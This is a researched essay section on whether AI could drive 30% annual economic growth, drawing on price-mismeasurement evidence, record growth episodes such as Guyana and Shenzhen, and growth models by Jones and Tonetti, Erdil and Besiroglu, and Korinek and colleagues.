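He measured light in lumen-hours, and an old 75-watt bulb gives slightly more than a thousand of them in an hour. His figures, which Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) republishes, show that buying 1,000 lumen-hours took about 42 hours of work in Babylonia around 1750 BCE, 5.4 hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. An hour's work bought about eight times as much light in 1800 as in Babylonia, an improvement of 0.06% a year. From 1800 to 1992 the gain was about 45,000-fold, or 5.7% a year. Some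 of that gain came from a general rise in wages rather than from better lamps.

Nordhaus then compared the true price of light with a traditional price index, which tracks the prices of the things people buy to produce light. Over almost two centuries, starting in the early nineteenth, the traditional index overstated the rise in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or nearly 4% a year.

An invented example shows how such an error arises. A household spends $10 a year on candles, which cost $1 each and give 100 lumen-hours. One year it switches to lamp oil, which costs $1 a bottle and gives 1,000 lumen-hours. The statistician has no earlier price for lamp oil, so the price index tracks candles until the switch and oil afterwards. Neither price has changed, so the index stays flat. The household still spends $10, so the official figures show no growth in its consumption of light, although it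 now gets ten times as much. If this happens at three changes of technology, the figures miss a thousandfold gain.

### The effect on the historical multiple

Lighting is an extreme case. Food, for instance, has changed much less, so an error of 4% a year for the whole economy is not believable. Nordhaus concluded only that growth in real wages and output may have been significantly understated.

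A much smaller error would change Jones's result. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply income about 700-fold. Jones divides this by the historical rise in American income, which gives seven if that rise was 100-fold. The answer would be only one if official figures had missed a further sevenfold gain, which would take an error of about 0.9% a year since 1800. DeLong's fourfold allowance for better and more varied goods would make the historical rise 400-fold. The 25 years of growth would then be 1.8 times the historical rise by division, and would contain 1.1 times as many doublings.

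Lindgren points out that the survival floor must be adjusted with the same corrected index. With DeLong's allowance, the floor falls from about $620 a year in 2024 dollars to $155.

Lindgren's physical minimum is about $155 under the most favourable conditions, and an ordinary population could not live on that today. The figure is so low because an index for everything people buy gives a lot of weight to goods that have improved greatly, while survival depends mostly on cheap grain. American income is therefore still only about 100 times what it costs to stay alive, and the additional fourfold gain consists of goods that people at subsistence could not have bought. Jones's argument is about technology, and new goods are a large part of what technology has produced, so the corrected multiple suits his comparison better.

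### Why new goods are hard to count

Growth in real output is the average growth across all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If people spend 2% of their money on computing and get 57% more of it, total output rises by about 1.1%. The same improvement would have counted for much less when computers were rare. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

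Over long periods, estimates of growth can take almost any value, depending on which year's prices are used as weights. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour worked in the United States was equal to a thousandth of a person calculating by hand in 1900, and to about a trillion people in 2005. The computing available in 2005 would be worth far more than the rest of the economy if valued at what a clerk cost in 1900, but it is a small part of the economy at 2005 prices.

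Statistical agencies avoid this choice by chain-linking. They compare each year only with the year before, using up-to-date weights, and multiply the yearly changes together. This works well over short periods, when people buy much the same things at the start and the end. But over two centuries, a hundredfold rise in real output does not mean 100 times as much of any particular collection of goods. The same would be true of the 706-fold rise in Jones's comparison.

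Chain-linking also leaves out much of the benefit of a new product. In its first year, the product has no earlier price to compare with, so the index usually begins with the change from the first year to the second. In principle, economists can use a reservation price, the price at which nobody would have bought the product, as its price in the year before it existed, but nobody can observe that price. Nordhaus could not solve this problem for computing either. His tests include only tasks that the machines of each period could do, so he thinks the cost of computing has, if anything, fallen faster than his figures show.

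Official figures already adjust for some improvements in quality, but the results vary a lot. An official American index of personal computer prices implies an improvement of 33% a year for 1990–2004, while Nordhaus's measure shows 78% a year for 1990–2002. After ten years at these rates, the two would differ by a factor of 18. Not all of the difference is an official mistake, because a computer is more than its processor. In late 2005, a $218 processor was part of an $809 computer, and the other parts were probably getting cheaper more slowly.

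### Unmeasured growth in the future

The same measurement problems would affect 25 years of growth driven by AI. If official figures capture two-thirds of the true doublings, past and future, Jones's 100-fold past gain is really 1,000-fold, and the 706-fold future gain is really about 19,000-fold. The future gain still equals 1.4 histories when measured in doublings, but dividing it by the past gain now gives 19 histories instead of 7. So mismeasurement helps the case for 30% growth only if statisticians missed a larger share of past growth than they will miss of future growth.

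The share of improvement that official price indexes miss varies over time. Coyle and Hampton compared their CPU figures with the official price index for chips. Between 2000 and 2005, the official index implied an improvement of about 6% a year, while their figures showed 57%. After 2015, both showed about 3% a year, although GPUs were still improving by 21% a year.

If AI mainly produced new kinds of goods, official figures might miss a larger share of growth than before. When a chatbot improves but its subscription price stays the same, the improvement adds nothing to measured output per subscriber unless statisticians adjust for quality. People could then experience changes equivalent to 30% growth while the official rate was far lower. Conversely, if official figures showed 30% growth, true output would probably be growing even faster, so the forecast is more demanding if it refers to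 measured output.

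## The fastest-growing economies and the limits of catching up

Some single technologies have improved by 30% a year for decades, but whole economies rarely grow that fast. Output per person has grown at that rate in two small countries, Guyana for six years and Equatorial Guinea for ten, and both had just started pumping oil. Total output in the Chinese city of Shenzhen grew nearly that fast for thirty years, largely because millions of people moved there.

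| Economy | Period | Measure | Growth per year | Total multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guyana | 2019–2025 (6 years) | Output per person | 35% | 6.0 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1991–2001 (10 years) | Output per person | 33% | 17 |
| Shenzhen | 1979–2009 (30 years) | Total output | 26% | 979 |
| Shenzhen | 1980–2019 (39 years) | Total output | 21% | 1,519 |
| Shenzhen | 1980–2019 (39 years) | Output per person | 10% | 38 |

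### Two oil booms

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began producing oil at the end of 2019. According to the World Bank, output per person then grew by 43.5% in 2020, 18.9% in 2021, 62.1% in 2022, 33.0% in 2023 and 43.0% in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is 14.8%. The International Monetary Fund's report *Guyana* (2025) puts average growth in total output at 47% for 2022–2024, the highest in the world.

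Most of this growth came from oil. In 2024 oil output rose by nearly 58% and the rest of the economy by just over 13% (IMF 2025). For 2023, the World Bank put these figures at 45.9% and 12.3%, and named construction, manufacturing and agriculture as the main sources of growth outside oil. Growth of 12 or 13% is still remarkable, and suggests how fast a small country can build when it has the money and can buy equipment abroad. (Goods imports equalled 93% of GDP in 2019.) But while output per person rose fivefold between 2019 and 2024, unemployment fell only from 13.2% to 11.9%.

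Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa, has the longer record. In FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, output per person rose 17-fold between 1991 and 2001. Growth in 1996, 1997 and 2001 alone multiplied output per person almost sixfold, while growth in the other seven years averaged about 16%.

Even the average for the decade is doubtful. World Bank figures in StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of Equatorial Guinea* (2024) show total output growing by 67% in 1996 and 150% in 1997. In 1999 the IMF had reported 29% and 71% for the same two years. If the IMF's figures for 1996–1998 were right, output per person rose only about ninefold over the decade, or 24% a year. The estimates probably differ partly because oil went from a small share of the economy to most of it, so the growth rate depends heavily on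 the price at which statisticians value a barrel.

Oil production rose from 17,000 barrels a day at the end of 1996 to 83,000 two years later. Investment in 1996 was 113.5% of the country's GDP, which was possible because foreign companies paid for much of it. In 1997 the government's oil revenue was only 13% of the value of oil exports. GDP counts what a country produces, whoever owns it, so much of the measured gain never became income for the people who lived there.

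The boom also reversed. The IMF (2016) found that total output shrank by an average of 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2014, largely because oil and gas production declined, and then by 7.4% in 2015 after oil prices fell. By 2024 output per person was 61% below its 2008 peak.

Neither country had to invent anything to grow this fast. Foreign companies brought drilling methods that they already used elsewhere.

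### Shenzhen

Shenzhen was a small border town next to Hong Kong when it became one of China's first special economic zones. Its total output in 2009 was 979 times that of 1979, according to Beijing Review (2010). At that pace, total output rises 706-fold, the multiple in Jones's comparison, in about 29 years, which is about four years longer than in the comparison.

Shenzhen's output per person grew much more slowly than its total output. In *广东经济特区成立 40 周年发展成就*, a review of the first 40 years of Guangdong's special economic zones by provincial and city statisticians, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report that total output grew 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, while output per person grew 9.8% a year. Their figures imply that the population grew about 41-fold, from roughly 320,000 to 13 million. Migration therefore accounts for about half of the doublings in output. Shenzhen Government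 Online describes Shenzhen as a young immigrant city and puts its permanent population at 17.98 million at the end of 2024.

The migrants mostly came to work with existing methods. Hong Kong firms kept their sales offices at home and put their factories across the border, and the early exports were mainly simple goods assembled for foreign buyers. Exports from Guangdong's three zones grew by 38.4% a year between 1980 and 1992. Low taxes helped. *中国の経済発展における経済特区の役割とその進化*, a Japanese paper on the zones' role in China's development, gives a company tax rate of 15% in the zones, against 33% for joint ventures inland. It also reports that the zones took in a sixth of China's foreign direct investment.

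But special status was not enough to produce growth like Shenzhen's. Shantou, another of the Guangdong zones, does not border Hong Kong. Its economy started four times as large as Shenzhen's and grew 97-fold over the same 39 years.

Physical counts are better evidence than output of how fast people can build and staff a city. Zhang and colleagues report that Shenzhen had 643 hospital beds in 1980 and 51,318 in 2019, an 80-fold rise, while the number of teachers grew 59-fold. Beds therefore grew about 12% a year and teachers about 11%, which is very fast for four decades but roughly half the growth rate of the city's output.

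Shenzhen's growth slowed as the city got richer. Growth averaged 5.5% a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Shenzhen Government Online, although the city was by then spending 6.67% of its output on research and development and raising that spending by 12.9% a year. This slowdown is what we would expect if inventing new methods is much slower than adopting old ones, but it is only weak evidence because the pandemic fell in the same period.

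Guyana, Equatorial Guinea and Shenzhen all drew on a much larger outside economy, which the world as a whole can't do. They imported machines, money or workers, and sold most of the extra output to foreigners.

The best reply on behalf of the forecast is that AI might substitute for workers from outside. In Shenzhen, construction, transport and management kept up with 26% growth for three decades, though only on the scale of a city and while workers kept arriving. If machines had done all the newcomers' work, the same output divided among the original 320,000 residents would have meant a rise per person of about 1,500-fold. Output per person could rise very rapidly in roughly this way in an economy whose machines build more machines, but Shenzhen is no evidence that anyone could build machine workers as fast as human workers arrived.

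### The best 25 years

Over 25 years, the period in Jones's comparison, the fastest national growth rates are much lower. The next table gives the fastest 25 years in each country's series. The data for China and South Korea are the World Bank's, from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China* and *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. The data for Japan start in 1950 and are from the Penn World Table, in FRED's *Purchasing Power Parity Converted GDP Per Capita (Laspeyres)*.

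| Country | Best 25 years | Growth per person per year | Multiple | Years at 30% for the same gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1984–2009 | 14.6% | 30 | 13.0 |
| China | 1990–2015 | 9.1% | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| South Korea | 1966–1991 | 8.4% | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Japan | 1950–1975 | 7.2% | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Jones's comparison | any | 30% | 706 | 25 |

At China's pace, a 706-fold rise would take 75 years. Starting in 1945 instead of 1950 raises Japan's multiple to about 7, because it includes the first years of recovery from the war.

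The three Asian countries grew by catching up, and Japan's case is the best documented. Okazaki, in *Lessons from the Japanese Miracle*, attributes its growth to two sources. One was the gap between Japanese technology and the best in the world, which Japan could close by importing methods and the institutions that went with them. The other was a large farming population that produced little per worker and could move to better-paid work in the cities. Japan's output per person rose from 11% of the American level in 1945 to 69% in 1973 and 85% in 1991. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 36% in 1955 to 6.5% by 1990.

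Japan, South Korea and China grew quickly by moving farm workers into factories that used foreign machines and methods. By the start of the 1990s, Japan had run out of both farm workers to move and foreign technology to adopt. Its output per person grew by only about 0.5% a year from 1991 to 2010, according to the Penn data. South Korea has slowed down in the same way, to 2.3% a year between 2014 and 2024, which is close to the steady 2% of the United States.

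A technology gap doesn't produce fast growth by itself. Japan had been importing Western methods since the nineteenth century, but it rose only from 30% of the American level in 1870 to 41% in 1940. Economists disagree about what changed after the war. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott credit postwar legal reforms, which ended the power of the head of a farming household to keep his heir on the land. Okazaki gives more weight to a system of employment offices that the wartime government built to staff munitions factories and that later placed rural school-leavers in city jobs. On either account, Japan needed different institutions before it could make full use of technology it had been free to copy for decades.

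### How much growth catching up could supply

American output per person is about 3.5 times the world average, so world output per person would rise 3.5-fold if every other country reached the present American level and the United States did not grow. This would take a little under five years at 30% annual growth, and about 14 years at China's best pace.

This limit is fairly tight. A decade of 30% growth multiplies output per person by 13.8, so even if the whole world caught up with the frontier in that decade, output per person at the frontier would have to rise fourfold, or by about 15% a year. Over 25 years, 30% growth amounts to nine and a half doublings, and catching up would account for fewer than two of them. The rest would require output per person at the frontier to rise about 200-fold, or by 24% a year.

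An individual poor country has more room to grow by catching up. Jones put average income in the United States at around 100 times that of the very poorest countries, so one of those countries could in principle grow at 30% a year for more than 17 years without any new technology. He doubted that AI would make this happen, because he had seen no argument that it would end the bad government and conflict that hold such countries back.

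Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled workers, and that AI could supply skill directly. He cited evidence that scores on cognitive tests explain much of the difference in income between countries. He also argued that skilled people who move from a rich country to a poor one typically earn nearly as much as they did at home, which suggests that their skills remain productive there.

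The high salaries that some skilled workers earn in poor countries are weak evidence of what the millionth engineer would add in a country with unreliable courts and power cuts. A few engineers or doctors can earn a lot because they are scarce, and many expatriates work for foreign employers who shield them from local conditions. Still, Davidson is probably right that a lack of skill is part of the problem, and cheap expert advice would help with it.

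Equatorial Guinea complicates Jones's side too. In 1999 the IMF's directors complained of persistent weaknesses in the country's governance, including large spending outside the budget and poor control over oil revenue. Bad government did not stop the fastest decade of growth in the table, because foreign companies could run the oil fields largely by themselves. AI firms might set up similar enclaves. These would raise measured output, but Equatorial Guinea's experience is not encouraging about how much the population would gain or how long the growth would last.

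### A millionaire's consumption for everyone

Davidson found much more room for growth by comparing the average person with rich individuals instead of rich countries. His hundredfold rise in 18 years would let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. Some people may consume $10 million or $100 million worth a year, and raising everyone to those levels would take a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold rise. He thought the hundredfold rise wouldn't need much new physical infrastructure.

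The first step is smaller than he supposed if output is measured by purchasing power. World output per person was about $24,800 in 2024, so $1 million is 40 times as much, which would take 14 years to reach at 30% annual growth.

Catching up can't account for most of that fortyfold rise. Output per person in the United States, the most productive large economy, is about $85,900, so reaching an average of $1 million a year would require about 12 times as much output per person as Americans produce now. Sharing income more equally wouldn't close this gap, because it leaves the average unchanged.

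Today's methods clearly can't give everyone the personal services that rich households enjoy. A rich household may employ a cook, a driver, a nanny and a gardener. Giving every person in the world one full-time cook would take as many cooks as there are people, leaving nobody to do any other work.

Factories and builders can, however, make more large houses, cars and private planes. These need land, materials, energy and runways, so it is hard to accept that little new infrastructure would be necessary. If the whole world could increase its stock of everything as fast as Shenzhen added hospital beds, it would have about 7.5 times as much after 18 years. Jones pointed out that more cars can also make travel slower by causing congestion.

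Some luxuries can't become common. Nobody can produce more old paintings or more houses on a particular stretch of coast, and people pay for these things partly because others don't have them.

Davidson's argument is strongest for goods made of information. Private lessons, legal advice, medical opinions and entertainment made for one person are expensive because they take hours of an expert's time. AI could supply them to everyone, and little besides computers would have to be built. Their prices would then collapse, so they might add much less to measured output than they would at today's prices.

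His example does answer one doubt about 30% growth, whether people could find uses for so much more income, because the rich already have. It also makes the undreamt-of inventions Jones pictures less necessary, at least for the first 14 or 18 years, because the products already exist, but we would still need new methods to make them at that scale. For the physical part, Davidson proposed that AI could direct versatile robots in factories and on building sites. A world with enough of those robots to replace 12 Americans per person would have gone far beyond catching up.

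## Growth models and the technology that 30% growth requires

Benjamin Jones assumes that people who are 706 times richer must have technology that is 706 times better. This is correct in the growth model economists usually start from, because machines in that model are of little use without workers to run them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, technology might have to improve only about 2.6-fold after that point. But if people still had to do a few essential tasks, most technologies could improve far more than 706-fold without making anyone 706 times richer.

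### When machines need workers

In the formula Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, each extra machine adds less output than the last but costs just as much to replace when it wears out. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and people start saving 40% of their income. They can keep adding machines until the capital is worth eight years of output, when replacements use up everything they save. By then output per person has risen by about half, and without better technology it rises no further.

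To become 706 times richer with today's technology, each worker would need about 3 billion times as much capital. Replacing the capital that wore out each year would cost more than 600,000 times the economy's annual output.

Nearly all of the rise therefore has to come from technology. If capital grows in step with output, output per person rises 706-fold when total factor productivity, A, rises 99-fold (79-fold with Philippon's slightly different exponent). If technology is instead measured by how much more each worker can do with it, it has to improve exactly 706-fold. Jones's premise is sound as long as labour stays scarce.

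### When machines do all the work

Now suppose that machines can do every job. Doubling the machines then doubles output, because nothing else is scarce, and the formula becomes Y = B × K, where B is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. People save part of this output and spend it on new machines, while some of the old machines wear out, so

growth = saving rate × B − depreciation

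Capital is worth roughly three years of output today, so B is about one third. With a constant population, 40% saving and 5% depreciation, output per person grows by 0.40 / 3 − 0.05, or 8.3% a year. It can keep growing at that rate without further technological progress, and would rise 706-fold in 82 years.

Saving more can't raise this rate to 30%, because at the present value of B people would have to save 105% of output. If they save 40%, B has to rise about 2.6-fold, from 0.33 to 0.875, but only once. Output per person then grows by 30% a year without any further change in technology. Standard growth accounting would show no technological progress over those 25 years, since the growth of capital would explain all the growth of output.

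The result depends on how one measures capital. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start their model with capital worth 2.5 years of output, while Korinek and colleagues use 3.5.

| Capital, in years of output | Growth with 20% saving | Growth with 40% saving | Rise in B needed for 30% growth, with 40% saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 3.0% | 11.0% | 2.2-fold |
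| 3.0 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 2.6-fold |
| 3.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.1-fold |

The saving rate matters even more. Jones and Tonetti put American investment at 20% of output, and at that rate the machine economy in the middle row would grow more slowly than the United States does now. Even with 40% saving, the economy in that row would shrink if depreciation were 20% a year, meaning that machines lasted only about five years. B would then have to rise 3.75-fold to produce 30% growth.

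The 2.6-fold gain doesn't include the invention of machines that can do every job. That invention might be the largest technical advance in history, and nobody knows how to express it as a multiple. The calculation also starts from today's value of B, at which a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year with people operating it. An economy without workers would have to buy robots to replace them, so B would fall at first unless the robots were very cheap.

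Past automation gives little reason for optimism about B. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American private business, the productivity of capital fell by about 1% a year between 1950 and 2023 because firms spread their capital over more and more tasks. But in the computer industry, capital productivity rose by 9.5% a year, fast enough for a 2.6-fold gain in about ten years.

### The price of an artificial worker

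The productivity of capital in such an economy would depend mostly on the cost of a machine that can replace a person. Erdil and Besiroglu put a number on this cost. In their model, people spend their savings on AI workers as well as on ordinary capital, and technology doesn't improve. Using the size of the American workforce and capital stock, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

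To estimate the cost, they start from a guess by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Enough AI hardware to match that would cost about $15,000. Each dollar of capital, including the AI workers, would then produce about $1.50 a year, 4.5 times as much as today, so saving about 20% of output would be enough for 30% growth.

This shows that 30% growth doesn't require continuous technological progress, but the result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which is uncertain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing as Carlsmith's guess, it would cost $150,000, and growth with 20% saving would be about 6% instead of 30%. The figure also covers only computing, so it might be enough for an AI that does accounting but not for one that does plumbing, which also needs a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as small compared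 with 30%, which is doubtful for computer chips. On the other hand, they assume that hardware never gets cheaper, which lowers their growth estimate. They also find that growth falls only slightly if it takes a few years to turn investment into working AI systems.

Their second argument implies that growth would keep speeding up. In models where technology comes from research, doubling the research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, even though ideas get harder to find. If AI did both research and production, doubling everything would therefore multiply output by about 2.5. The larger economy could build even more machines and do more research, so its growth rate would rise. Growth would speed up even if doubling the capital, with technology held fixed, less than doubled output, as long as it multiplied output by more than 1.6.

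Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. But in these models, if AI can replace workers cheaply in essentially every task, explosive growth follows from ordinary assumptions about saving and production.

### Land, energy and human income

Benjamin Jones doubted that more machines would always give people more of what they want. A larger fleet of self-driving cars, for example, doesn't get anyone across town faster. That requires a new kind of vehicle, so in this case a large rise in living standards would need better technology.

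Land is another obstacle. Suppose landowners receive a tenth of output, as in Kremer's example, and machines can replace land moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of one). To keep output growing at 30% a year on a fixed area of land, total factor productivity has to rise by about 2.7% a year, or 1.9-fold over 25 years. With the initial 2.6-fold gain, the total improvement is about fivefold, compared with 99-fold in the standard model.

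Energy sets a harder limit. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. A 706-fold increase would exceed a tenth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and another eight or nine years of 30% growth would require the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. By this rough calculation, the supply of sunlight would not prevent a decade of 30% growth, which would raise energy use 14-fold, but it would rule out a much longer period unless each dollar of output needed far less energy.

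Output per person can also rise without people consuming much more. Official GDP figures exclude the electricity and spare parts that firms use up in production, but count every new machine as investment. An economy that put 90% of its output into building machines would need B to rise only 1.2-fold to grow at 30% a year. People would have to live on the other 10%. If they had previously consumed 80% of output, they would need more than seven years of this growth to regain their old standard of living.

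Davidson thought 30% growth could last longer if output included what AIs and robots consume for themselves, as in Korinek's virtual AI economy. But Jones compares living standards, so the relevant measure is human consumption, and its average can hide large differences between people. When machines do all the work, their owners receive all the income, and people who own no capital depend on what the owners or the government give them.

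### Weak links

The machine economy grows so easily because no task in it needs a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) considered what happens if some tasks do need a person. They drew on the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease", in which growth depends less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve, called bottlenecks or weak links.

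In his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones described a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Such machines have made corn so cheap that further improvements hardly affect GDP, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent. Jones also cited Moore's law, the rapid and long-lasting improvement in computer chips. American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period. Travel across town and treatment for broken limbs have improved much less, and people spend a growing share of their money on such things.

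The share of income that goes to the owners of computers fits this account. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in American business during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computers spread. The share fell because the price of computers fell faster than their use grew.

Economists often represent weak links with this formula:

output = (Σ a_i × x_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

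Here x_i is the amount of task i that gets done, a_i is a weight for the task's importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and no amount of the others can compensate for its absence. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

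(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

A journey follows this rule with σ equal to one half. If a traveller spends half the time in the air and half on the road to and from the airport, an infinitely fast plane would only halve the journey time.

Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would make Americans about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that is infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of output. Output then rises by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75. If σ is one or more, no task is essential and output becomes infinite.

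### Making half of all tasks infinitely productive

Benjamin Jones told Davidson that if AI did half of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple, using an elasticity of two thirds, which he understood to be a standard value. Jones didn't state his elasticity, but a 50% rise corresponds to about 0.37 in the formula above.

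Both answers leave out the effect of workers changing tasks. If AI took over half of the tasks, the people who had done them could move to the remaining tasks, and twice as many people could work on each one. Output would then at least double, even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes this gain, which changes the exponent in the formula from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

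The next table shows how much difference this makes. It describes a simplified economy in which people initially do every task and all tasks are equally important. The last two columns give the share of tasks that AI would have to do with infinite productivity to raise output 706-fold.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 706-fold rise, workers stay | 706-fold rise, workers move |
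| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 99.99998% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 2-fold | 4-fold | 99.9% | 96% |
| 2/3 (Davidson) | 4-fold | 8-fold | 96% | 89% |

Davidson's fourfold rise would sustain 30% growth for about five years, the eightfold rise for about eight, and Jones's 50% rise for about a year and a half. So even on Davidson's assumption, 25 years of 30% growth, which would raise income 706-fold, requires AI to take over at least 89% of what people do. With weak links, that increase in income requires most technologies to improve much more than 706-fold. The opposite is true when machines can do everything.

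The evidence on the elasticity favours the lower values, though not decisively. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Davidson's two thirds is near the top of the range. Korinek and colleagues note that other estimates of the elasticity between tasks are above one. None of these estimates comes from a case in which tasks became a thousand times cheaper, so they are weak evidence about changes that extreme.

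Davidson also argued that growth could be fast before the weak links started to matter. Jones saw no reason for such a delay, since the price of a service falls as soon as its supply expands. Davidson's better reply was that a growing population of AIs could move on to whatever people still valued, for example by designing robots for construction or inventing treatments that greatly extend life. In effect, he was predicting that AI would remove the weak links one after another, so the question is how fast it could do so.

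### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti tried to answer that question from the record of past automation. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. They used official American data for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries over somewhat shorter periods.

No official statistics show what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

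From these figures, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same, but gains follow as the machine improves. By their account, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, even with machines still improving at the old tasks.

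They then simulated a future in which better technology leads to more automation, and automation speeds up research. They ran the simulation under two sets of assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business generally, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

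If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so growth must pass 30% in the two decades before that. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones presented a newer run in which growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

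Growth in the slow simulation also speeds up eventually. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero and population grows by 1% a year, growth approaches 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If machines can never do the last few percent of tasks, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Growth looks almost the same in these cases for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from today's figures which one to expect.

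The dates are much less reliable than the mechanism. In the slow simulation, the extra income in 2060 was 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January version, 13% in March and 15% in Charles Jones's slides. Jones and Tonetti warn in the January version that ChatGPT's estimates of automation are the paper's weak point. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the lower limit on machines' advantage in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The fast simulation's problem is its initial growth rate of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate.

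Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a US government competition for them in 2005. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

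Korinek and colleagues use a similar model for a much shorter period, from 2026 to 2030. They choose how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves, and then calculate the effect on the economy.

| Scenario | Share of human tasks AI can affect, 2030 | Share of cases in which firms use it | Fall in cost per case | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
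| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | +32% |

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compared AI's effect in one scenario to that of the internet, and in another to that of the internet and electricity arriving at once. It said the extreme scenario had no historical precedent. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

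Yet the total gain of 32% is only slightly more than one year of 30% growth. By the paper's approximate formula, improved productivity accounts for roughly half of the gain and additional capital for most of the rest. So output already rises about twice as much as measured technology, even though people still do most of the work.

The model leaves out some of the main reasons to expect explosive growth. It doesn't include advances in robotics or further automation from better research. In the model, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues say the model probably underestimates such effects.

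Their figures can also be used to estimate how much AI could raise output without capable robots. Cognitive jobs make up 62.4% of American employment. Suppose AI did all of this work with infinite productivity, everyone in those jobs moved to physical or personal work, and capital kept pace with output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise about sevenfold, enough for seven and a half years of 30% growth. An elasticity of 0.3 gives about five years, and one of two thirds about eleven. To sustain 30% growth for 25 years, AI would have to transform physical work as well.

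### Whether the past is a good guide to the last tasks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all of its parts ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Its parameters come from decades when AI could do little research, but AI might help scientists search for ideas more efficiently. The essay suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment, and letting better machines help people with the remaining bottleneck tasks.

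The argument about directed research is reasonable, since fixing weak links is profitable. But companies have always had this incentive, and the historical rate of automation already includes their response to it. For automation to speed up, they would have to become better at fixing weak links, and more research effort alone doesn't guarantee that.

Digital workers are a more serious challenge to the estimates. Past machines did particular jobs, so engineers had to automate the economy task by task and left the hardest tasks for last. An AI that could learn most jobs would take over many tasks at about the same time, so past rates of automation would be a poor guide to its progress. Erdil and Besiroglu essentially assume such an AI from the start, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation assumes that automation continues gradually.

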